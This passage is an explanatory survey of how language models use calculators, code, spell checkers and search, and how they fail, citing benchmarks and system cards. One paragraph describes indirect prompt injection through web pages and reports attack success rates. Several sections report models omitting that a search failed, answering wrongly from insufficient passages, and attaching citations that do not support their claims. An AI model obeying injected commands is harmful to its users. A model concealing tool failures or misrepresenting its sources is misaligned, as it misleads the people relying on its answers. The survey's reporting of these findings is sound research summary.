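| Tool-style format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
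| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy was 21 to 28 points higher with the working calculator than with the useless one, but all three models were still more accurate with no tool. At least 89.6% of the questions that a model got right with the working calculator but wrong with the useless one were questions it had also solved by written reasoning. The arithmetic in these problems was easy enough for the models to do themselves, so the calculator added little.

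The added material doesn't explain the loss, because the gap was even wider on the base version of the questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the procedure for making calls. That may overstate the procedure's effect, since a tool that returns nothing useful could itself cause wrong answers. The models were also fairly small and had only a plain calculator, so the result may not apply to larger models with a full code interpreter.

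*ReVision* (2026) tested a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 11,572 questions about images, with and without Python and web search. Tools raised accuracy on all six sets of questions, although the model got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them.

### Reasoning in words and running code

When researchers at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in 2021, they marked the calculations in the training solutions. Whenever a trained model produced one of these marks, a calculator filled in the result. Program-aided reasoning goes further: the model writes the steps of a solution as a program, and an interpreter runs it. A few worked examples in the prompt can be enough to get a model to do this. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) credits the approach to two 2023 papers, by Chen and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues.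 Schick and colleagues' Toolformer, also from 2023, learned where to insert tool calls by keeping the ones that helped it predict the text that followed.

In program-aided reasoning, the model reasons in code instead of words, and a separate program carries out the steps. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested these two changes separately on 40 kinds of task, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks. They averaged the results of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

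| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in words | 17.2% |
| The model writes code and works out the output itself | 17.4% |
| Python runs the same code | 48.8% |

Writing code made almost no difference unless Python ran it. When the models had to work out the output of correct code themselves, they got it wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Running code can also lose answers, because a model that simulates faulty code sometimes reaches the right result anyway. Tong and colleagues express the net gain from running the code as

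P(code right) × e − P(code wrong) × r,

where e is the chance that the model misjudges the output of right code and r is the chance that it gets the right answer despite wrong code. "Wrong code" here includes programs that crash. The first product was 33.1% and the second 1.6%, which gives a net gain of 31.5 percentage points.

But even with Python, just over half of the answers were wrong, because the models wrote programs that failed or solved the wrong problem. Tong and colleagues mostly used models weaker than the leading reasoning systems, though smaller tests on frontier models gave broadly similar results. All the tasks also had answers that a program can verify, which favours code.

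Another experiment suggests that running the code matters. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested reasoning models of 4 and 30 billion parameters that had just solved one step of a difficult problem with Python. The researchers left the working program and its output in view but told the models that they could no longer run code. Accuracy was then at most 0.4%, even when the models could revise their answers.

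### Problems that only code can reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that code lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Their proof uses a hypothetical function that assigns each input a random string of m bits, which only the tool can look up. Without the tool, a model has to guess the string, and its chance of success is 2^−m, or less than one in a million for 20 bits. The proof has little bearing on ordinary calculations, because those follow rules that a model could in principle work through in writing.

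They also make an argument that is closer to practice, based on the length of the text. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, but a model that wrote out every check would need at least ten million. Because there is a limit on how much a model can write, some calculations fit within it only as code. This assumes a fixed method, since a clever argument might avoid the ten million checks. Having room for a program also doesn't mean the model will write the right one.

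Lin and Xu tested the claim on 512 difficult competition problems, with 256 attempts at each. On 15.4% of the problems, the model with Python succeeded at least once and the text-only model never did. The reverse was true of 1.8%. The Python model's lead was largest on problems that suit a standard algorithm, but it was still about 9 percentage points on the most abstract ones. The model sometimes used code to test a conjecture before working out a proof.

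However, the model with Python had gone through reinforcement learning, while Lin and Xu label the text-only model in this comparison only as Qwen3 8B. Some of the difference may therefore come from training. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts also shows only that a model can solve it, not how likely a single answer is to be right. The benefit varies by subject. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports very little improvement on geometry, the smallest gain among four types of problem.

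### Right answers with weaker reasoning

Access to code can improve a model's answers while making its explanations worse. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems where Python is useful but not sufficient. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% without Python to 43.3% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-4.1-mini fell slightly, from 30.0% to 28.7%.

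The researchers then compared the reasoning in solutions that reached the correct final answer. With Python, models sometimes tried many cases and treated the resulting pattern as a proof. On average, solutions written with Python left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% without it. GPT-5, as the judge, rated the reasoning without Python better in 52.4% of comparisons.

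These differences are small, and the judge preferred the reasoning with Python for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. A valid solution can also omit steps in the reference solution by taking another route. The gap widened as models made more tool calls, though harder problems may lead to both more calls and weaker reasoning. Missing steps matter to a student or mathematician who needs a proof, but may not matter to someone who only needs the number.

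### Spell checkers

The simplest spell checkers look up each word in a list and flag any that are missing. This lookup is as dependable as a calculator's arithmetic, but it can't detect a correctly spelled word used by mistake. It would miss the error in "We had ice cream for desert" because the list contains both "desert" and "dessert". Programs such as Aspell and Hunspell also suggest corrections by finding listed words with similar letters or sounds.

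A spell checker can catch some of these mistakes by using the surrounding words. *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) describes a checker that used counts of word sequences from the web. It corrected 94% of the errors in a test, compared with 66% for Hunspell. It corrected 99% of misspellings that weren't words but only 65% of those that formed another real word.

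Word lists also flag correct words they don't contain, especially names. In 2024, the campaign I Am Not a Typo checked names given to babies in Northern Ireland against Microsoft's UK English dictionary. The dictionary rejected 1,430 of 3,367 names, or 42%, according to The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* (2024). Cambrian News, a Welsh newspaper, reports that Microsoft has since added hundreds of names. Ordinary words can be missing too. *LipSpell* (2026) found that Aspell's dictionary contained only 70.3% of the correct words for one set of English misspellings from Wikipedia.

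Spell checkers that use context can still miscorrect names. A program tested in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) changed "Beatty" to "Beauty", and tended to repeat such mistakes every time a name appeared in an article.

Language models use much more context. Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, compared them with conventional spell checkers in nine languages, not including English. They used the F0.5 score, which combines precision (the share of changes that are right) with recall (the share of errors corrected) and gives more weight to precision. These are some of the results, with 100 as the best possible score:

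| Language | Aspell | Hunspell | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 36.7 | 36.8 | 69.1 | 87.2 |
| Indonesian | 33.9 | 29.4 | 47.0 | 75.1 |
| Turkish | 7.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 | 75.5 |
| Bulgarian | 3.9 | 11.2 | 33.6 | 48.7 |

The language models had an advantage because the researchers had trained them on 5,000 sentences in each language from the same collections as the test. Two other conventional checkers also beat the smallest model, JamSpell in Bulgarian and SymSpell in Turkish. Even the larger model was far from perfect in Bulgarian.

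Extra training also seems to help with grammar correction. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), it raised GPT-4o's F0.5 score by 22 points on a test consisting mostly of essays by English learners. Without such training, a model may change too much. *Evaluating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Grammatical Error Correction for Brazilian Portuguese* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 caught more spelling and grammar errors than Microsoft Word and Google Docs but made more wrong changes. GPT-4 still had the best F0.5 score, while GPT-3.5 scored below both Word and Google Docs. GPT-3.5 also made unnecessary edits to 54 of 484 sentences, compared with six for GPT-4.

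It helps to check radiology reports for meaning as well as spelling, because a spell checker won't catch "left" written in place of "right". According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Gertz and colleagues put such mix-ups, misspellings, omissions and insertions into 200 reports. GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, and senior radiologists found 89.3%. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, GPT-4o found 348 of 397 inserted errors, or 88%, while three other models found between 73% and 83%.

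Inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and detection rates don't show how often a model raises a false alarm. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for newer models that received no worked examples.

A spell checker can also screen the input to another tool. If a model passes "strawbery" to the letter-counting program, the spell checker will flag it before the program counts two r's. It won't flag "berry", which is spelled correctly. To catch that mistake, the software has to compare the tool's input with the word in the user's question.

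## Attaching search and retrieval

Calculators and spell checkers follow fixed rules, so they can't supply facts such as who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. A language model that never learned the name can only get it from a document. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with retrieval, which finds the document.

### From question to cited answer

For the award question, a typical system works like this:

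1. The model, or the software around it, turns the question into a search query, such as "Jerlov Award 2018 winner".
2. A search program compares the query with a stock of passages, which are short pieces of documents, and ranks them by how well they match.
3. The software puts the best few passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer in the usual way, one token at a time, with the passages as part of its input.
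5. The model adds a citation to the passage that it presents as its source.

Older search programs rank passages by the words they share with the query and give rare words more weight. Many newer ones also use embeddings. A neural network converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The program then scores each passage by cosine similarity,

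q·p / (|q||p|),

where q is the query's list and p is the passage's. With lists of only two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against one at (1, 0), so the first passage ranks higher. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

The score measures how alike two texts are, not whether the passage is true or contains the answer, so an announcement of the Jerlov Award from another year may score nearly as high as the one for 2018.

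### How search differs from a calculator

Unlike a calculator, which returns the right result when given the right sum, a search engine given the right query returns what somebody wrote, which may be false, outdated, irrelevant or incomplete. It also nearly always returns something, because some passage ranks first even when none is useful.

Attackers can also hide commands in a web page in the hope that a model will read and obey them, which is called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of 1,810 such attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that an attack succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary searches.

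### When the search finds nothing useful

If a search fails, the model should say so. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention the problem. OpenAI reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic ran a related test on Claude Opus 4.7, using prompts that asked for an unavailable tool or referred to missing context. CCStartup (2026) reports scores of 89.5% for the unavailable tool and 91.8% for the missing context, so the model still failed on roughly one prompt in ten.

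OpenAI's preprint on hallucination gives a reason to expect such failures. Tests that give no credit for abstaining still reward guessing when a search finds nothing decisive. The proof does not depend on where a model gets its information, so it covers models with or without search. Retrieval still reduces hallucinations, according to the preprint.

### Partial evidence

Retrieved passages are often on the right subject but don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite, plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

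Sufficient text can still be false. Joren and colleagues chose this definition so that a program could apply it without knowing the right answer. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro label 115 difficult examples, and its labels matched human ones on 93%.

They then used it to sort questions from three collections. In one of these, Musique, each question requires combining two to four facts. Musique comes with its own passages, but Gemini judged them insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled questions. Raising the text limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made only a modest difference, and raising it from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost none.

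Retrieval made the models answer more questions, but it also made them abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is welcome, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text in the prompt may raise a model's confidence. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

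Leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came from training, some were correct guesses between two options, and some relied on the passage for one missing fact and on training for the rest. Withholding every answer when the passages are insufficient would lose these correct answers along with the errors, so it is worthwhile only when errors do enough harm.

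Joren and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts errors from the model's own confidence and the label "sufficient" or "insufficient", then withheld the answers with the worst scores. The share of right answers among the rest was up to 10% higher than with confidence alone. The label added nothing for Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, on Musique. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence was already enough to flag most of the errors.

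Training was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained open models on examples where "I don't know" replaced some answers. In many cases the trained models answered correctly more often, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

### When the document and the model disagree

Retrieved text may also conflict with an answer the model learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records. They altered the answers in the documents, from slightly wrong to absurd, and gave the documents to six leading models of the time. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when their token probabilities showed low confidence in their own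 answer.

The way a falsehood is written also affects whether a model accepts it. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared false evidence made by swapping a name in an existing text with false evidence that a language model wrote from scratch to support the wrong name. Models were much more likely to accept the newly written text, which was coherent. But when they received evidence for both sides, they tended to favour the answer they had learned in training.

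Neither the document nor the model's memory deserves trust in every case. Suppose documents of some kind are right 90% of the time, the model's memory is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree and one of them is right, the document is the right one in

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%

of cases. If the model's memory is right 95% of the time, the document's share falls to 32%. Deferring to documents more when confidence is low, as the models in *ClashEval* did, is therefore sensible as long as the confidence is accurate. It gives no protection against a false page about something the model never learned, which is when people most need a search.

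Documents can also contradict each other. Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient unless it contains enough information to tell which answer fits the question. If the text describes two people named Mia who play different sports, their home towns might show which one the question is about. A date or an official source might help decide between two reports that give different figures for the same event. However, the ranking program doesn't necessarily put the better report first.

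### Misreading a good passage

The models that Joren and colleagues tested usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions, even when the passages contained enough information to answer the question. Some of these answers were marked wrong only because the passage disagreed with the answer key. In other cases, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic.

The position of a passage in the prompt can also matter. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when it was near the beginning or the end. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents. Adding passages makes the prompt more likely to include the right one, but can also make that passage harder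 for the model to use.

Better search and better reading remove different errors. Suppose a search finds sufficient passages for 80% of questions, and the model answers 10% of those questions and 40% of the rest incorrectly. Overall, 16% of its answers are wrong. A perfect search would reduce this to 10%, and perfect reading of sufficient passages would reduce it to 8%.

### Citations that don't support the claim

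A model may write a sentence from memory or misread the page it cites, so a link next to a sentence doesn't guarantee that the page supports it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) had people examine the citations of four AI search engines. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

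A 2026 test of newer products found a similar problem. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news topics. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

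To check a cited answer, the reader has to open the page to see whether it makes the claim, and then judge whether the page is reliable. In Forum AI's test, 35% of the answers to foreign policy questions cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT. An answer can accurately report what an RT article says about Russia's wars and still be poorly supported.

Many users probably skip both steps. Which?, a British consumer organization, found that about half of AI users, and about two-thirds of frequent users, trusted the information they got to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. The six AI search tools it tested often made mistakes and misread information.

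### Error rates with and without search

The clearest way to measure what search adds is to give one model the same questions with search on and off. CCStartup reports that, in OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.2, up to 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with browsing and 10.9% without it. If the questions were the same in both settings, search removed almost half of the faulty responses.

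These figures are OpenAI's own, and they depend on how it tested the model. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and an AI grader with access to the web. The grader may accept a false claim if it finds the same page that misled the model.

The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole responses. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, AIgazine reports that 0.8% of claims are wrong and 5.8% of responses contain at least one major error. The two rates are compatible because a response contains many claims. If each of seven claims has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 5.5%.

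Newer system cards make the effect of search harder to see. The card for GPT-6 Astra reports results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, which OpenAI expects to produce far more errors than normal use. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the card doesn't compare either model with search on and off. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes results on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

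Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models scored substantially higher on search tasks than on questions answered from memory, and concludes that tools with web access are more trustworthy. But the tasks are different, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

### Legal research tools

Law was an early test of retrieval in commercial products, because lawyers need real cases and some suppliers had promised hallucination-free citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University put just over 200 legal questions to three such products. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

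By that definition, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. The legal tools did better than a general chatbot but fell far short of what was promised.

The difference from GPT-4 doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone, though, because the companies' products had their own instructions and search programs, and possibly other models, any of which could have contributed. The products have also changed since 2024, so the percentages are mainly useful as history. They still show that a specialized, well-kept collection of documents doesn't by itself prevent false or badly supported answers.

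### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

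The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Attributions were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Because the 45% includes attribution problems, an answer could be entirely true and still be counted for crediting the wrong newspaper.

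Gemini raised the averages considerably. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. If each of the four assistants gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Gemini's rate for significant problems of any kind was 76%, and the others averaged about 35% on the same assumption.

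There had been some progress since February 2025, when 51% of answers had significant problems in a BBC test on questions about its own news. The comparable figure in the EBU study was 37%.

The study shows what answers people were likely to get when they asked these assistants about the news in 2025. It can't show whether search helped, because it didn't test the same questions with search off. Its categories also don't distinguish between a search that found the wrong article and a model that misread the right one.

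Forum AI's test from May 2026 is the closest to a newer version, though it used different questions, chatbots and graders. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of all responses contained at least one verifiable factual error. The Straits Times reports that the rate for election questions was almost 36% on average and almost 52% for Grok. It also reports that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure includes matters of judgement as well as false statements.

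Forum AI used AI judges, which agreed with the consensus of its human experts 86% of the time, so the 30% could be off by several points in either direction. Since the EBU's 20% covers only major accuracy problems, the two figures don't show that chatbots got worse between the studies.

### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the test began in mid-July 2026, according to the Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* from TRT Haber.

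Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found recurring problems with outdated information and with rules that differ between the four UK nations. Several chatbots presented one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. This is a typical result of partial evidence, since a source may be right about England but not cover Scotland.

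TRT Haber gives examples that show different kinds of failure:

- Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210 on 4 August. Full Fact worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.
- Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to some asylum seekers, although a rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025.
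- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister. Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team had won the European Championship in both years.

Gemini's answer about small boats must have come from recent information, since its starting figure was three days old. A calculator would have returned the same number, because the error was in choosing which figures to subtract. A search for the official half-year total could have avoided it.

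DeepSeek's answer could have come from training data collected before July or from a search that returned an old article. The outdated asylum payment could have come from either source too. A final answer alone doesn't show whether the chatbot searched, so these errors can't be counted as failures of retrieval. A tester would need to record every query and every passage that reached the model to tell the causes apart.

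A single round of questions would miss the changes in the football answers. A chatbot that searches can give different answers on different days because the model chose different tokens, the search results changed, or it searched on only one of the days. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, told TRT Haber that the chatbots gave right and outdated answers in the same confident tone, and urged AI companies to have their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change over time.

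## Deciding when the model should call a tool

A chatbot with a search tool can still give an outdated answer if it doesn't search. Some part of the system has to decide, for each question, whether to call a tool, and there are three common policies:

- The software calls the tool for every question of a certain kind, such as every request to count letters.
- The model sees a description of the tool and decides for itself.
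- The software estimates the model's chance of being right unaided and calls the tool when that chance is below a threshold.

### When a call is worth its cost

Suppose a right answer is worth V and a call costs c, which covers fees, waiting time and any risk the tool brings. The model's chance of being right is p without the tool and t with it. Answering directly is worth pV on average, and calling the tool is worth tV − c. The call pays when

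(t − p)V > c, or p < t − c/V.

With t at 97%, V at 1 and c at 0.02, the system should call the tool whenever the model's chance of answering correctly without it is below 95%. If a wrong answer also loses 3 points, turning a wrong answer into a right one is worth 4 points, and the threshold rises to 96.5%. If errors carry no penalty but a slow search raises c to 0.20, the threshold falls from 95% to 77%.

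The policy works only if the confidence figure is accurate. Suppose the figure is 97% when the model's true chance of being right is 87%. The software skips the call and gets 0.87 on average instead of 0.95, a loss of 0.08. The opposite error, a figure of 87% when the true chance is 97%, leads to an unnecessary call and a smaller loss of 0.02.

Good calibration on average isn't enough either. A model might be right 99% of the time on half of its questions and 75% on the other half. If it reports 87% confidence for every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but the software calls the tool every time and averages 0.95. If it reports 99% for the first half and 75% for the second, the software calls the tool only for the second half and averages 0.97.

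The formula also depends on t, which varies from question to question. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes need, which is how far the model falls short without the tool, from utility, which is how much the tool changes the result. A question about a little-known birthday that no web page gives has high need but no utility. When the number of calls is limited, the model should use them on the questions with the largest t − p, which aren't always the hardest. A search that raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 97% is more useful than one that raises it from 10% to 15%.

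### How well small models choose

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Cheng, Fan and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested how often models call a tool when they need one. They gave four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

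A sum that is easy for one model may be too hard for another, so each model first answered every question ten times without the tool. If it got any of the ten wrong, the question counted as needing a tool for that model. The model then received the tool and chose whether to call it. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which it skipped a call it needed (underuse) or made one it didn't need (overuse).

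| Questions | Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 41.7% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 26.5% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.2-3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 54.0% |
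| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-8B | 69 | 146 | 108 | 494 | 31.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3-4B | 103 | 153 | 189 | 372 | 41.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 130 | 122 | 467 | 30.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 164 | 104 | 491 | 32.8% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator in 25% of the 2,085 cases where it needed it and 31% of the cases where it didn't, so it was slightly more likely to call the tool when it didn't need it. Qwen3-8B called the calculator in 76% of the 578 cases where it needed it, but more than three-quarters of its calls were unnecessary. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B skipped more necessary calls than it made unnecessary ones, so the same model may overuse one tool and underuse another.

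A model that never called a tool would be mismatched only on the questions that needed one. Its mismatch rate would have been lower than that of the models' own choices in seven of the eight tests, all except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. But the mismatch rate counts unnecessary and skipped calls equally, so a lower rate doesn't make never calling a good policy. With the numbers used above, skipping a needed call can lose most of the value of a right answer, while an unnecessary call loses about 0.02.

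The definition of need is strict. A model that is right 95% of the time on a question has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, yet a tool call would barely be worth making at that level of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found that the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 26.2% with 5 runs to 32.0% with their usual 10 and 34.7% with 15. The definition also ignores utility. For example, a web search may return the same falsehood that a TruthfulQA question is about.

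### Between the need and the call

A model might skip a necessary tool call because its activations don't encode the need for a tool, or because they do but this information doesn't affect its behavior. To find out which, Cheng and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on models' activations. One predicted whether a question needed a tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call one.

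The classifier for tool calls worked well almost everywhere in the networks. The classifier for whether the model needed a tool worked well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, probably because a hard factual question, unlike a long sum, often looks easy.

In the last layers, at the final token of the question, where the model produces its next token, the two classifiers' weights had nearly unrelated directions. The directions should be similar if the signal for need drove the calls. They were also nearly unrelated in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, with a cosine similarity of −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for TruthfulQA.

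For each question, Cheng and colleagues then compared whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B needed a tool, whether the classifier read a need from their activations, and what the models did. In most of the mismatches, the classifier was right about the need and the model did the opposite, often even when the classifier was almost certain. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because the classifier could have learned a shortcut, such as the length of a sum, that the model never uses to judge difficulty. The evidence about calls is stronger, because shifting the activations along the direction for calling reversed between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, depending on the model and the task. The researchers had no comparable test for need, and they describe their result about it as a correlation.

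### Larger models

Wu and colleagues tested larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They asked each one to describe 500 things that people had mentioned in real chatbot conversations, such as a singer or an electrical part. An AI judge scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, the share of questions on which the model searched.

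| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
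| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

None of the models did better when it could choose whether to search than when it searched every time. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither varied its choice by question. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and scored no higher than it did without searching.

The last column overstates the possible improvement. It uses the better of two answers after the judge has scored both. GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling, so its answers vary, and picking the better of two raises the score even if the search contributes nothing. A real system would also have to choose before the answers are scored.

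Searching can also make answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the topics accurately from memory, and a search lowered the score on 32% of those. One was "Sky Blue", which the model had correctly described as a colour. Searching helped with 44% of the 350 topics that the model did not describe accurately from memory.

Models also show overuse when they call tools that have nothing to do with the question. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models still called one in 19.8% of test cases, and open models did so in 37.5%.

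Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found that models also overuse tools on easy questions. They built a set of tasks that mixes those that need a tool with those that don't, such as naming the capital of France. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent overuse, though this model is well behind the best current ones.

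### Asking the model whether it needs a tool

The easiest remedy to try is to change the prompt. Sun and colleagues told six models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, to use tools "only if necessary", but this barely changed their behavior. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, including necessary ones. With that prompt, Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones.

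The developer can also ask the model separately whether it needs a tool. When Cheng and colleagues tried this on arithmetic problems, their four models mostly acted in line with their own "yes" or "no", but those replies correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23). On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every question and then never searched, which made its decisions perfectly consistent with its replies but no better informed.

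Asking the models first whether they needed a tool also changed between 18% and 49% of their arithmetic decisions. A developer who tests a model this way may therefore learn little about how it behaves when a user simply gives it a problem.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, having models reason in writing before deciding whether to call a tool prevented some unnecessary calls. But it broke tool use in the Llama models, which wrote that they were going to call a tool and then produced no valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B.

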